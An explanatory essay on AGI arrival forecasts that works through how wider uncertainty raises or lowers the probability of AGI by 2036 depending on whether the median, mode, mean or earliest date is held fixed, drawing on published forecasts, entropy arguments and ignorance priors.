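# Whether wider uncertainty about AGI's arrival raises or lowers its near-term probability

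## What a forecast of AGI's arrival contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. People in the field call an estimate of when it will arrive a "timeline". A full timeline is a probability distribution that divides 100% among the years in which AGI might arrive and, if the forecaster wishes, the possibility that it never does. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have all published timelines. The dates matter to governments and to people choosing careers, since preparing for AGI in 2028 differs from preparing for it in 2060. Many forecasters put the middle of their timeline in the 2030s or 2040s and add that they are very unsure.

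Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster, asked when AGI will arrive, says "around 2040, but I am very unsure". People disagree about whether her uncertainty should raise or lower the probability of AGI within ten years, by the end of 2036.

One answer is that wider uncertainty raises the near-term probability of AGI. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2040 would give the next ten years no probability, so becoming less certain means moving some probability into those years.

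The other answer is that wider uncertainty lowers the near-term probability. Large projects run into unforeseen obstacles and finish late far more often than early, so most of the probability added to account for the unknown should go to dates after 2040.

Her sentence is too short to settle the matter, because "around 2040" could describe several different features of a distribution.

### The parts of a distribution

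The most useful way to read a timeline is by cumulative probability, the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date. This probability starts near zero and cannot fall as the date gets later. The near-term probability is its value at the horizon, which here is the end of 2036.

The median is the date at which cumulative probability reaches 50%. The mode is the most likely date. The mean is the probability-weighted average of the dates, and a small chance of a very late arrival can make it years later. The 80% interval runs from the date with 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%, which leaves a 20% chance that the arrival date falls outside it.

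The median, mode and mean of a symmetric bell curve are the same. Timelines are lopsided, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive arbitrarily late. Forecasters therefore often use a log scale, on which equal steps are equal ratios, so 5 to 10 years is as far as 10 to 20. A bell curve on that scale becomes a lognormal distribution in ordinary years, which climbs steeply to an early peak and then trails off for decades. Sigma, the standard deviation in natural-log units, measures its width. A sigma of 0.8 puts about two thirds of the probability within a factor of 2.2 of the median.

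Give the forecaster a lognormal with a median of 14 years and a sigma of 0.8, and her timeline looks like this.

| Part of the forecast | Years from the end of 2026 | Date | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 80% interval | 5.0 | end of 2031 | 10% |
| Mode | 7.4 | spring 2034 | 21% |
| Ten-year horizon | 10 | end of 2036 | 34% |
| Median | 14 | end of 2040 | 50% |
| Mean | 19.3 | spring 2046 | 66% |
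| End of 80% interval | 39 | end of 2065 | 90% |

A forecaster could accurately summarise the same forecast as 2034, 2040 or 2046. If she then becomes more uncertain, her new probability for 2036 depends on which of those dates she keeps fixed.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) ran into this problem. It told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people within a few years, and many readers took the title as a prediction of the date. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 in April 2025. By November he was summing up his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", almost the same words as the forecaster above (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines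 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*).

### Published forecasts and what they forecast

Kokotajlo has also published his whole curve, which the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought. The curve is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a somewhat higher bar than AGI as defined above. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord splits the curve by US presidential term, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. The first three add up to 76% by January 2037, so a forecast can be very wide and still put three quarters of its probability within roughly ten years.

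Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038, 12 years away, and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. By transformative AI he loosely means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The near end of his interval is a quarter of the median wait and the far end is about eight times as long, so his distribution is skewed toward later dates even on a log scale, where a lognormal would be symmetric.

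The newest distribution, from the AI Futures Project, has moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that what they call top-expert-dominating AI, the same threshold as on Kokotajlo's curve, will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

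Like many AGI timelines, the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 are conditional. They assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would put the unconditional probability of AGI arriving by a given date lower.

The August update also contains a small example of the dispute. The group's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035, of an "automated coder", meaning AI that the leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of unknown unknowns. His doubt lowered the near-term probability, and could hardly have raised it, because the model had already placed most of the probability early.

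The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and others, gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers it gave between 20 April and 11 May. The panel's definition of AGI is unusually exact. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The panel forecast the year in which more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system arrives.

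The median expert put this at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, said 2047. All these dates assume that agreement comes before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is only approximate because the medians come from separate answers. Their overall probability then reaches 50% in the later 2050s, several years after the stated median of 2050.

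The panel answered before the METR estimate appeared. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most recent forecasts of AI progress have proved too slow.

Researchers' forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on how a survey words the threshold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. For the full automation of all occupations, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap between the medians is hard to explain except by the framing of the question. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *Artificial General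 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

The curves from these surveys also depend partly on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a continuous distribution to each respondent's three points and then combine the distributions. Both steps require judgement, and the shape of the far tail, where nobody supplied a point, depends heavily on the type of curve the analyst picked.

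Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, estimate when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. In early 2026 the estimate was August 2032, from about 1,800 forecasters, according to a copy of the page kept by the Longterm Wiki.

| Forecast | When made | What has to arrive | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, reproduced by Ord | by March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
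| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | around the start of 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |
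| Metaculus, via Longterm Wiki | early 2026 | First general AI system announced | August 2032 | |
| AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors* | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |

### Ord's case for broad timelines

The medians in the table run from about 2028 to 2050. Ord thinks this sort of spread is the main reason each person's own forecast should be broad. Informed people have long disagreed about AGI, even after seeing much the same evidence. Someone with a narrow forecast must therefore think it very unlikely that any of these peers sees the matter more clearly, although in a dispute between equals the other person does so half the time. The peers also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

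Ord adds that the forecasters who supposedly disagree also have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each drew a distribution for when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks simply mixing them would be a reasonable approach.

How far the argument reaches depends on who counts as a peer and whether the disagreement is about dates. Some of it is about thresholds, as the researcher survey shows. Ord grants that some also comes from people with similar forecasts emphasizing different parts of them, with one side stressing that AGI could come within a few years and the other that it probably won't. The evidence can also change faster than the spread of opinion. Ord's premise in March was that there was too little evidence to pin down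 a date, but by November Lifland and colleagues thought they had enough to put about half of their probability on the next fourteen months. Someone persuaded by the METR estimate has a reason to discount forecasts made before it. The estimate is rough, though, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

Ord recommends wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but he doesn't claim that it always raises the near-term probability. He wants governments to hedge against an early arrival, and he tells people who work on AI risk that they probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

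Deferring to peers can also either raise or lower the near-term probability, because mixing two forecasts averages their near-term probabilities. If the forecaster with 34% by the end of 2036 gives a quarter of her weight to Kokotajlo's curve from March, her figure rises to about 44%, ignoring the difference in thresholds. If she gives that quarter to the expert panel instead, it falls to about 30% or a little less.

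## What is held fixed when a forecast is widened

Mixing other people's forecasts into a timeline can change both its median and its width. Holding the median fixed while stretching the distribution around it isolates the effect of width.

Take a lognormal timeline with a median of m years from now. On a natural-log scale it is a bell curve centred on ln m, so a horizon of t years lies ln(t/m) away from the median, and dividing by sigma gives the distance in standard deviations. The cumulative normal function, written Φ, converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(−1) is 16%, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is therefore

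Φ( ln(t/m) / sigma ).

If the horizon t comes before the median m, ln(t/m)/sigma is negative. A larger sigma brings this fraction closer to zero but keeps it negative, so the chance of arrival by then rises towards 50% without passing it. If the horizon comes after the median, the fraction is positive, and a larger sigma lowers the chance towards 50%. At the median the fraction is zero for every sigma. The cumulative curves of a narrow and a wide forecast with the same median therefore cross once, at the median.

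With a median of 15 years, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance of AGI within | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1 | Sigma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| 10 years | 21% | 34% | 39% |
| 15 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 years | 92% | 76% | 68% |

The 80% interval runs from 8 to 28 years at a sigma of 0.5, from 4 to 54 years at 1, and from 2 to 103 years at 1.5. Widening the forecast raises the probability of AGI by a larger factor at shorter horizons. Increasing sigma from 0.5 to 1.5 less than doubles the chance of AGI within ten years but multiplies the chance within three years by about 200.

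If the median is 3 years away instead of 15, it falls within the ten-year horizon, and the chance of AGI within ten years drops from 99% to 89% to 79% as sigma grows. Advice to be less sure therefore raises the ten-year probability of someone with Ord's median of 2038 and lowers that of someone with Kokotajlo's median of 2030.

Many forecasters' distributions already have a sigma well above 0.5. Ord's wait until a 10% chance of AGI is a quarter of his median wait, which corresponds to a sigma of about 1.1 for the part of the curve before the median. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Adamczewski reanalysed gives the same ratio, with median answers for machines outperforming people at every task of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A forecaster with a median of 15 years and a sigma of 1.1 already gives AGI a 36% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and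 widening sigma to 1.5 adds only three points.

### Other curves

The result doesn't depend on the distribution being lognormal. Statisticians call the general operation a median-preserving spread, which, as *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) explains, moves probability away from the median while keeping the median fixed. Probability that starts before the median can then only move earlier, so the probability that AGI arrives by any given date before the median cannot fall.

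A forecaster can become more uncertain about when AGI will arrive without changing its near-term probability, by keeping everything before her median where it is and spreading only the later half further into the future. With the median fixed, greater uncertainty can't lower the probability of AGI by an earlier date, but whether it raises that probability depends on how much of the new uncertainty falls on the early side.

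A forecaster who treats uncertainty as symmetric in years rather than in ratios can use a normal distribution centred 15 years away and cut off at the present. A standard deviation of 5 years gives a 16% chance of AGI within ten years, and a standard deviation of 10 years gives 26%. Widening the distribution raises the near-term probability, as it does in log-space, but by less.

At a standard deviation of 20 years, the ten-year chance goes back down to 23%. The curve puts 23% of its probability in the past, and removing that part moves the median to almost 21 years. If she recentres the curve so that its median stays at 15 years, the chance is 34%. Anyone who widens a forecast in a spreadsheet can shift the median by mistake, because cutting the curve off at the present moves it.

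The one answer to *AI Timelines*, a question thread on the Alignment Forum, calls the lognormal a good first guess but considers its tails too small at both ends. It suggests several replacements, including the log-logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but gives more probability to very early and very late dates. A log-logistic with a median of 15 years and the same 80% interval as the lognormal with a sigma of 1 gives a 33% chance of AGI within ten years, against the lognormal's 34%, and a 6% chance within three years, against 5%. The proportional difference is large only in the first year, when the chances are 1.0% and 0.3%.

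Real forecasts can differ from a lognormal by more than that. A lognormal with Kokotajlo's median and his 27% chance of arrival by the peak has a sigma of about 0.6 and would reach 90% around 2035, but his own curve doesn't reach 90% until after 2050.

Fitting the wrong curve can badly distort the tail of a single respondent's forecast. Adamczewski gives the example of a researcher who put the chance within 150 years at 90%, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Earlier analysts had used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so can't generally match a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski used curves that match all three, but this made hardly any difference across the whole survey.

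### Fixing the mode, the mean or the earliest date

The effect of widening on near-term probability depends far more on which quantity the forecaster holds fixed than on which family of curve she uses. If she holds the mode of a lognormal fixed, widening makes the median later, because the median equals the mode times e^(sigma²). With a mode of 5 years, the median is 6.4 years at a sigma of 0.5, 13.6 years at 1 and 47 years at 1.5. The chance of arrival within ten years is Φ( ln(10/5)/sigma − sigma ), which falls from 81% to 38% to 15% across those three sigmas.

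For horizons before the mode, widening first raises the chance of arrival and then lowers it. The chance of arrival within 3 years is 2% at a sigma of 0.3, almost 8% at 0.7 and 3% at 1.5. At first, the curve spreads into the early years faster than the median moves later, but after that the shift in the median has the larger effect. For horizons at or after the mode, widening lowers the chance from the start.

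If a forecaster widens a lognormal forecast but keeps its mean, the median has to come closer, because the mean is e^(sigma²/2) times the median. With a mean of 15 years, raising sigma from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5 raises the ten-year chance of AGI from 29% to 54% to 68%, well past the 50% ceiling that applies when the median is held fixed. At a sigma of 1.5, the median is under 5 years. It would be odd to become less sure about when AGI will arrive and conclude that it will probably be here within five years, and few people are likely to reason this way on purpose.

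*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains another problem with the mean. Anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no mean date unless they leave those cases out. Averages across people can also be distorted by extreme answers. When Adamczewski tabulated the years by which researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away.

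Some people reason instead from an earliest possible date, such as five years from now, and treat everything they don't know about the remaining work as possible extra delay. Because a delay can't be negative, adding one can lower the chance of AGI by a given date but not raise it. If the extra delay follows an exponential distribution, its standard deviation equals its average, so the expected delay and the uncertainty rise together. With a five-year minimum, the chance of AGI within ten years is 63% if the extra delay averages 5 years, 39% if it averages 10, and 22% if it averages 20.

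If a forecaster widens her forecast but keeps both a five-year minimum and a 15-year median, her probability of AGI within ten years rises, because she has to spread the added uncertainty on both sides of the median. The minimum alone therefore doesn't make that probability fall. With a lognormal distribution for the wait after year five, the ten-year probability rises from 8% to 24% to 32% as sigma goes from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5.

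When a forecaster widens a lognormal but keeps fixed the date by which it reaches a given cumulative probability, the chance of arrival rises for every earlier horizon and falls for every later one. Keeping the median fixed is the 50% case. Keeping the earliest date fixed is the extreme case of 0%, and the chance falls for every horizon of interest because all of them come later. The table gives the ten-year chances, including one for a forecaster who keeps "a 20% chance within 3 years" fixed.

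| What stays fixed | Chance within t years | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 15 years | Φ( ln(t/median)/sigma ) | 21% | 34% | 39% |
| Median, 3 years | the same | 99% | 89% | 79% |
| Mode, 5 years | Φ( ln(t/mode)/sigma − sigma ) | 81% | 38% | 15% |
| Mean, 15 years | Φ( ln(t/mean)/sigma + sigma/2 ) | 29% | 54% | 68% |
| 20% date, 3 years | Φ( ln(t/date)/sigma − 0.84 ) | 94% | 64% | 48% |
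| Earliest date, 5 years | 1 − e^(−(t − earliest)/average delay) | 63% | 39% | 22% |

The three columns stand for a sigma of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, except in the last row, where they stand for an average delay of 5, 10 and 20 years.

### What people mean by "about 2040"

A forecaster who says "around 2040, but I am very unsure" has named a date 14 years away without saying which feature of her forecast it is, such as the median or the mean. How greater uncertainty changes her probability of AGI by the end of 2036 depends on which one she means.

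| 2040 is her | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1 | Sigma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 37% | 41% |
| Mode | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| Mean | 34% | 56% | 70% |

If a forecaster gives a date as the mode of her distribution and a listener takes it as the median, the listener will think that her uncertainty makes AGI by 2036 more likely, when under her own distribution it makes it less likely. The two can disagree about the effect of uncertainty even if they agree on everything except whether the date is a mode or a median.

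Experiments outside AI suggest that people often do mean the mode when they give a best guess. Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, showed participants a distribution and asked for their best guess of the next random draw from it. Most guesses were close to the mean, median or mode, and the majority of these matched the mode. Only 5% of forecasts came from thinking in percentiles, as one would to find a median.

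*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) found the same habit in nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve question about what people expected to earn in four months' time. The question didn't specify a mean, median or mode, so the paper tested all three. If people report medians, for instance, their actual earnings should be above the forecast as often as below it, whatever else they knew when they answered. The answers failed the tests for the mean and the median and passed the one for the mode. Forecasts of US economic growth by Federal Reserve staff, whose models aim at averages, passed only the test for the mean.

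This is indirect evidence about AGI, because the participants in the experiment could see the distribution and people have earned wages before. Published AGI forecasts are also more explicit than conversation. The LessWrong post guesses that most people mean the median, because forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold use it, as do the research group Epoch AI and the AI Impacts survey. That seems right for a year given with a stated 50% chance, but it is more doubtful for an offhand "about 2040". The simplest check is to ask the forecaster whether AGI is as likely to arrive before 2040 as after it. If she thinks a later date is more likely, 2040 isn't her median.

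A detailed scenario can be harder to interpret than a single date. The year in *AI 2027*, for example, has had at least three meanings. In Filan's (2026) interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later and 2027 was only the modal year, but changing the date would have required a great deal of rewriting. Lifland added that one could debate whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, which implies roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

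Under all three readings, widening the forecast lowers the chance of AGI by dates well after 2027, but by very different amounts. In the larger table, at a sigma of 1.5, holding the 3-year median fixed gives a 79% chance within ten years, while holding the 20% date fixed gives 48%.

Forecasting by writing a step-by-step story also tends to produce an early date. Suppose a project has five steps, each most likely to take one year, and their durations independently follow a lognormal with a sigma of 0.8. A writer who gives every step its most likely length finishes in five years. The median for the whole project is about 12 years, because a step can overrun by several years but can't finish more than one year early. Widening the forecast while holding the median at the writer's five years would therefore keep the median about seven years too early.

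Lifland's team tried to avoid a related problem. A story that follows the most likely course of each month would never include a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though the chance of it happening at least once over two years is 52%. Lifland thought the team had probably still included too few surprises.

Newspapers later mistakenly mixed the mode and the median. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the output of the team's new model with the old modal year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, a slip of two to three years. Measuring from the mode of 2027 makes the slip about a year longer, but that extra year comes from switching statistics, not from a change in his forecast.

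Ord, in his Forethought essay, suspects that most people take a named year as the point after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. They treat the date more as a deadline than as a median, so a forecaster who honestly gives a median of 2040 has a 50% chance of looking wrong.

### When the median moves as well

Forecasters who become less sure sometimes hold no feature of their forecast exactly fixed. Halstead's correction to the AI Futures Project's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changes both the median and the spread, and the two effects can be roughly separated. The model's chances of an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, fit a lognormal with a median of about 1.8 years from August 2026 and a sigma of 1.2. Halstead's own chances for those dates, 60% and 80%, fit a median of 2.3 years and a sigma of 1.5.

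If he had widened the curve without moving the median, the two probabilities would have fallen to about 66% and 84%. So roughly half of the reduction came from widening the curve and half from moving the median later, which matches his comment that unknown unknowns should push the median later.

For horizons before the median, moving the median later lowers the probability of AGI, while widening the curve raises it. In the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay, one commenter reported that deferring to other people's views made their distribution a bit wider and its median longer, yet raised their probability of very short timelines. These changes are consistent. If a forecaster goes from a median of 5 years and a sigma of 0.8 to a median of 6 years and a sigma of 1, her probability of AGI within two years rises from 13% to 14%, while her probability within ten years falls from 81%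 to 70%.

The formula also gives the point at which the two effects cancel. Someone with a median of 15 years who doubles sigma from 0.5 to 1 keeps the same ten-year chance, 21%, if her median moves to 22.5 years. A longer delay would leave the chance lower than before. If she widens sigma from 1 to 1.5 instead, her median only has to move from 15 to 18.4 years to cancel the increase. Many published forecasts already have a sigma of about 1 for dates before the median, so a correction of three or four years for obstacles or habitual optimism would outweigh a good deal of further widening at the ten-year horizon.

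Widening the forecast from a sigma of 1 to 1.5 raises the chance of AGI within three years from 5% to 14%, and the median would have to move from 15 years to 34 to undo that increase. The argument that uncertainty makes AGI more likely in the near term is much stronger for the next three years than for the next ten.

### How far widening can go

With the median fixed at 15 years, the chance of AGI within ten years rises toward 50% as sigma grows. That limit is a poor estimate of the chance under complete uncertainty, because the formula approaches 50% for every horizon before the median, however short, and puts the other half of the probability beyond any given date. The chance of AGI within one year is 0.3% at a sigma of 1, 4% at 1.5 and 18% at 3. At a sigma of 10 it is 39%, and the 80% interval runs from about 21 minutes to more than five million years.

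A forecaster can see what current AI systems fail at, and she knows much more about next week than about the 2040s. Her confidence about the short run therefore limits how wide her whole lognormal distribution can be. If her median is 15 years and she is sure the chance of AGI within one year is at most 2%, sigma can't exceed about 1.3, and her ten-year chance can't exceed 38%. If she allows 5% for the coming year, the ten-year limit rises to 40%.

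## What ignorance alone implies about the date

So far the forecaster has had a median to widen around, but someone who knows almost nothing about AGI has to find one first. Some people think humility is enough to determine it, because a humble forecaster should spread her probability as widely as she can, and a wide spread puts most of it on late dates.

### The argument from entropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, set out this argument in order to refute it. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an invented dialogue, mostly about a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy that put the median date at 2050. A character called Humbali argues in four steps that Yudkowsky, who expects AGI sooner, should move towards the report's estimate.

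1. Yudkowsky puts more probability on the years before 2050, so he packs more into each possible year than the report does.
2. His distribution therefore has lower entropy.
3. Anyone who might be wrong should move towards a distribution with higher entropy.
4. So Yudkowsky should move his median later.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If year i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

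−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A forecast that puts all its probability on one year has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely years give 1 bit, 100 give 6.6 bits and 1,000 give 10 bits. The first two steps are sound if the two distributions have similar shapes. For example, a lognormal gains one bit of entropy each time its median doubles while sigma stays the same.

Yudkowsky attacks the third step by applying it to a more extreme case. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about as long again. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away has far more entropy than the report's, but it also implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali admits that anyone who announced such a figure would sound overconfident.

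Entropy counts every year equally, and there are many more distant years than near ones. If a forecaster spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next N years, the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 10/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. A forecaster can therefore be extremely unsure which year AGI will arrive while being extremely sure that it won't arrive in the next millennium. No distribution has the most entropy unless something limits how late AGI can come.

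Higher entropy can raise the near-term probability of AGI. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive in the 2060s and thinks each year of that decade is equally likely. Her distribution has 3.3 bits of entropy. If she instead spreads her probability evenly over the next hundred years, her entropy doubles to 6.6 bits and her probability for the coming decade rises from zero to 10%.

Humbali falls back on the claim that a median of 30 years, with the probability spread over about a century, is as uncertain as anyone could be. On this view, a later median would mean claiming that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will. But the same reasoning would defend a median of 10 years or 300, since any forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to come before her median as after it. Humbali also tells Yudkowsky to move towards the views of people Humbali finds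 credible, but that is an argument for deferring to peers, as Ord's is, and it doesn't depend on entropy.

Yudkowsky moves his own estimates a little later because he has noticed that events usually take longer than he guesses. This adjustment is based on the direction of his past errors and doesn't depend on any argument about entropy.

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made the related mathematical point in the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, where he debated Kokotajlo and Cotra. Entropy is relative, he said, so calling one distribution over AGI's arrival "more uncertain" than another doesn't mean much until someone chooses a typical timescale. For a lognormal with median m, the entropy in natural-log units is

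ln m + ln sigma + 1.42 if time runs in years,

ln sigma + 1.42 if time runs in log-space.

A lognormal forecast with a median of 15 years and a sigma of 1 has more entropy in log-space than one with a median of 60 years and a sigma of 0.5, but less entropy when time is measured in years. The first forecast gives a 34% chance of AGI within ten years, and the second gives about 0.02%. The choice of scale therefore decides whether a forecaster who moves towards more entropy gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving within ten years or almost rules it out.

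In 2023, Erdil's median forecast for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. He gave a 50% chance that a model based on growing computing power captured most of what mattered. If it didn't, he would fall back on the longer timescales typical of technologies that people think are possible but have no concrete plan for building. His late median therefore depends on how long such technologies usually take, which is what someone who disagrees with him should dispute.

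### Choosing the scale and its limits

Suppose the forecaster accepts that she must choose a scale and spreads her probability evenly along it. If the scale is years and the last possible year is a century away, the next decade gets 10%. If she allows a thousand years, that decade gets 1%.

In log-space, an even spread between a and b years from now gives the chance of AGI within t years as

ln(t/a) / ln(b/a).

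If AGI's arrival date is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 years from now, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 50%, because 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 are equally wide on that scale. This probability depends as much on the chosen endpoints as on the scale.

| Even spread over | Scale | Chance within 10 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 years | Years | 10% | 50 years |
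| 0 to 1,000 years | Years | 1% | 500 years |
| 0.1 to 100 years | Log | 67% | 3 years |
| 1 to 100 years | Log | 50% | 10 years |
| 1 to 1,000 years | Log | 33% | 32 years |
| 5 to 100 years | Log | 23% | 22 years |

These forecasters have specified only the earliest and latest times AGI could arrive. Setting the earliest time at 0.1 years from now makes AGI as likely to arrive between five weeks and one year from now as between 10 and 100 years from now. Only the current forecasters who expect AGI soonest would accept that. Setting it at 5 years rules out AGI before the end of 2031, which Ord, Kokotajlo and Lifland would all reject.

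Ord repeated his 80% interval, from about 3 years to beyond 100, in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. An even spread in log-space with that interval has a median of 17 years and gives a 37% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years. Ord's own median is 12 years, so something besides the range leads him to expect it sooner.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, thinks a forecaster should spread probability evenly over the years up to an end date only if she has good reason to be confident that AGI will exist by then. Otherwise, the probability she gives each year is as arbitrary as the end date, and it drops suddenly to zero after that date.

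### Rules for something that hasn't happened yet

Statisticians have tried to find a starting distribution that doesn't depend on such choices. The best-known candidate for a positive quantity of unknown size is Harold Jeffreys' prior. If W is the whole wait for AGI, from the first serious attempt to the arrival, this prior gives W a density proportional to 1/W. It is the only density that stays the same when the forecaster changes units, say from years to days, and it gives equal probability to any two intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio.

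Jeffreys' prior needs a lower and an upper limit on W, because 1/W adds up to infinity at both ends. AGI hasn't arrived yet, so the time already spent sets the lower limit, but the forecaster has to choose the upper one. The lower limit is 70 years if the count starts in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. If the latest possible date is a century from now, the prior then gives a 15% chance of AGI in the next ten years. If it is a thousand years from now, the chance is 5%.

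The physicist Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs no latest date, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993). It starts from the assumption that we are not observing the wait at a special moment, so that the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed, the wait ends within the next t years whenever that fraction is at least T/(T + t). The chance of this is

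t / (T + t).

The median remaining wait is therefore as long as the wait so far. Counting from 1956 gives a 10/80 chance, or about 12%, that AGI arrives in the next ten years. Counting from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field turned to deep learning, gives 10/24, or 42%. Davidson considers every starting date in this table except the last.

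| The wait began in | Because | Chance within 10 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.1% | about 9050 |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to write thought as symbols | 3% | about 2400 |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 11% | 2107 |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth conference | 12% | 2096 |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 28% | 2052 |
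| 2012 | Deep learning took over | 42% | 2040 |

The strongest argument for starting the count in 1956 is that AGI has been a central aim of the field from the beginning. The argument for 2012 is that earlier methods could never have reached AGI, so their failure is little evidence about the current one. That may be right, but a forecaster who restarts the count because recent progress looks impressive is no longer reasoning from ignorance. Doing the same in the past would also have misled her. In 1966, anyone counting from Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance by 1976, and restarting the count with each new method keeps the near-term probability high for as long as new methods keep appearing. If she can't decide between 1956 and 2012, weighting them equally gives 27%.

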